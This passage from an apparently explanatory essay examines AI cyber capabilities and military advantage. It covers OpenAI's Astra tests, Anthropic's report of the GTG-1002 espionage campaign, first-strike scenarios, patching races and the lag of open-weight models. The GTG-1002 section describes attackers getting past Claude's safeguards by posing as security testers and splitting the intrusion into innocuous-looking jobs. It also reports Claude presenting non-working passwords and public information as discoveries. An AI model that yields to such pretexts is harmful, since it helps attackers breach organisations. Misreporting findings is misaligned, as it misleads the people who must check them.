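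These results are hard to reconcile with Irregular's finding that Astra never beat a fully hardened target. The two groups may have used different targets or meant different things by "hardened". OpenAI also gave Astra the source code, which an enemy would not provide for its military software. Having the source code may have helped Astra less than it seems, because with four tries at each challenge, it solved 99.2 percent of another set that required analysing programs without their source code.

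OpenAI also warns that familiarity with the flaws may have inflated some scores. Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of known flaws, but in one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used another from its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol, and it found two zero-days during the test.

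The Critical level describes what a model can do to computers, not how it would affect a war. OpenAI designs its safeguards to prevent three kinds of disaster: an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of power stations or other infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars. OpenAI has not shown that Astra could cause any of them. An army also could not simply buy Astra's full cyber abilities, because the public version refuses advanced cyber requests and OpenAI decides who gets fuller access.

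### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it says is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

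| Stage | What the AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Chose the targets and tricked the model into helping |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped several organisations' networks at once | Gave almost no guidance |
| Breaking in | Found a weakness, then wrote and used the attack code, in one to four hours | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack, in two to ten minutes |
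| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and worked out what each one opened | Approved access to the most sensitive systems |
| Stealing data | Copied, searched and sorted it, in two to six hours | Decided what to keep, in five to 20 minutes |

The hackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. They also divided the attack into small jobs that looked harmless on their own. This worked for a while, but the volume of activity eventually exposed them. The government in the opening example might try similar tricks on an AI that refuses its orders, though a superintelligence might be much harder to fool.

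Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means four or five, the group got into about one target in seven. Claude also reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so people had to check its claims. If people did only 10 to 20 percent of the work, the same team could in principle run five to ten times as many operations, though the time spent checking would reduce that gain.

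Several security experts doubted the account. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card calling it "a marketing stunt", and reports Kevin Beaumont's complaint that Anthropic published none of the digital traces that would let others look for the same attackers. Dan Tentler, the founder of a security company, did not believe that the hackers could get results from AI models that nobody else could. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator that he was being manipulated by people who wanted "regulatory capture", or rules that suit their own company (The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*).

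Anthropic stood to gain from a story about how powerful its model was, but it also had to admit that hackers had got past its safeguards. The claim that the group used Claude in real intrusions is believable. The figure of 80 to 90 percent is much less certain, because outsiders can't see the logs and it isn't clear how to measure a share of hacking work.

Anthropic has since reported more cases of this kind. Its September 2026 threat report covers operations it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including a Russia-aligned campaign against more than 20 organisations, according to CyberScoop. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) adds that people often oversaw these attacks and no longer did the hacking by hand. This fits the account of GTG-1002 but does not independently confirm it, because both accounts come from Anthropic.

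### A first strike that disables retaliation

Hackers can spy successfully by getting into a few useful networks, but a disabling attack has to succeed nearly everywhere at once. In March 2025, Jim Mitre of RAND warned a US Senate subcommittee that AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon" (Mitre 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*). His example was an AI so good at exploiting flaws that its owner could launch a "splendid first cyber strike" and leave the enemy unable to strike back in cyberspace.

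The phrase recalls the "splendid first strike" of Cold War theory, which would have destroyed an enemy's nuclear weapons before it could fire them. In Mitre's far more limited version, the victim could no longer retaliate by cyberattack but could still launch missiles. He presented it as a possibility to plan for. SMA's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a talk he gave that June, notes that no such weapon existed.

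The attacker would first have to get into the right networks and stay there unnoticed until the strike. American agencies said in 2024 that the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon had kept access to some US infrastructure networks for at least five years. Judging by the hours in the GTG-1002 table, AI could shorten the preparation. But a defender may accidentally close a way in by replacing a computer or changing a password, and the attacker might not find out until the day of the strike.

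The strike would also have to be very reliable. For a 90 percent chance of disabling all 50 independent systems, the attacker would need a 99.8 percent chance of disabling each one. Even if the strike succeeded, a few of the victim's hackers might retaliate from another country, using borrowed laptops and access to the attacker's networks gained years before.

Nuclear forces are harder still to disable, because their command systems are largely separate from the internet. Until 2019, part of the American system ran on computers that used eight-inch floppy disks. Isolated computers can still be attacked. The Stuxnet program reached those at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, probably on a USB stick, and is thought to have wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges around 2010. But that attack took years to prepare, and Iran replaced the centrifuges. Some safeguards don't need a computer. Each British missile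 submarine carries a handwritten letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack destroys the government.

A cyberattack might still blind a nuclear power's warning systems or cut its leaders off from their forces. The victim might take this as the start of a nuclear attack and launch its own weapons while it still could. So a cyberattack that only partly worked might be more dangerous for the attacker than no attack.

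Attackers also find it hard to predict what damage they will do. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian armed forces used. The attack also cut off remote monitoring of thousands of wind turbines in Germany. Ukraine's forces found other ways to communicate and kept fighting. An AI could have sped up the intrusion without making Ukraine's response easier to predict.

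### Offence and defence over time

A newly discovered flaw helps an attacker until somebody fixes it on the target's computers. Writing the fix may take hours, but installing it everywhere can take months. If half the unpatched machines in a network of 1,000 install the fix every two weeks, 500 are still open to attack after two weeks and about 60 after eight, and an attacker may need only one. Warships and power stations can take much longer, because their operators can't easily stop them for an update.

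AI also helps defenders find and fix flaws. After its tests, OpenAI had Astra write reports and fixes for the flaws it had found, and passed them to the software's makers. AISI spent two weeks using AI models to search a copy of its own research platform for faults. The team found and fixed several real ones, including a wrong setting that would have let an intruder pose as other users. But a capable testing institute is likely to fix its faults sooner than an ordinary hospital or a remote army base.

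Defenders' use of AI also makes it harder to save up software flaws for a future war. If a state knows of 20 secret flaws in a rival's software, and the rival has a 10 percent chance of finding and fixing each one every month, the state will have between five and six left on average after a year. It would have to keep finding new ones or strike before it ran out, so better defence could tempt it to attack early. But if AI can find new flaws in hours, the state may be able to replace them easily.

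Attackers probably have the advantage for now, because the new tools find flaws in old software faster than owners repair them. RAND predicts that AI will eventually favour defence, but even if that happens, better code would not block every attack. GTG-1002 relied mostly on ordinary, freely available hacking tools, and software updates cannot stop an employee from giving a password to a convincing caller.

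### How long a lead lasts

The time other developers take to catch up is one indication of how long a state could keep an advantage in cyber AI. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI tested two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both from Chinese companies, and estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had found in 2025.

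How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the test. On the shorter tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, a long simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model almost seven months older, while V4-Pro did worse than another model seven months older that was not among the leaders even when it was released. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. But long attacks are closer to what an army would want, so the lag in military uses may be nearer seven months than four, or longer.

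If task length doubles every 4.7 months, a developer four months behind the leader can handle tasks a little over half as long, and one seven months behind can handle tasks about a third as long. That lead is useful but far smaller than the decades of superiority that Aschenbrenner imagines. With the same lag of four to seven months, an open-weight model as capable as Astra would appear between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

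A lead over another top company can be even shorter. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached roughly the same level as Mythos Preview within weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. A rival could therefore catch up without trying to build a cyberweapon. It could also copy some of the leader's progress. Reuters reports that Anthropic accused Chinese AI companies of trying to extract and reproduce Claude's abilities.

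The followers' models are also cheaper to run. A full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with the closed models in AISI's comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For the price of one $85 attempt, an attacker could make 71 with V4-Pro. Repeated attempts could make up for unreliability on easier targets, but they would not help with a step that V4-Pro cannot do at all. Developers also cannot withdraw open-weight models, and AISI found that the safeguards on GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro barely hindered its tests.

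We can learn little about secret government systems from these comparisons. A state might have a better model than any it allows its companies to release, or might get a company's newest model months before the public does. The state's advantage in cyber operations could also outlast its lead in AI. Hackers who used a better model to break into a rival's networks in January could still be there undetected in August, even if the rival has an equally good model by then.
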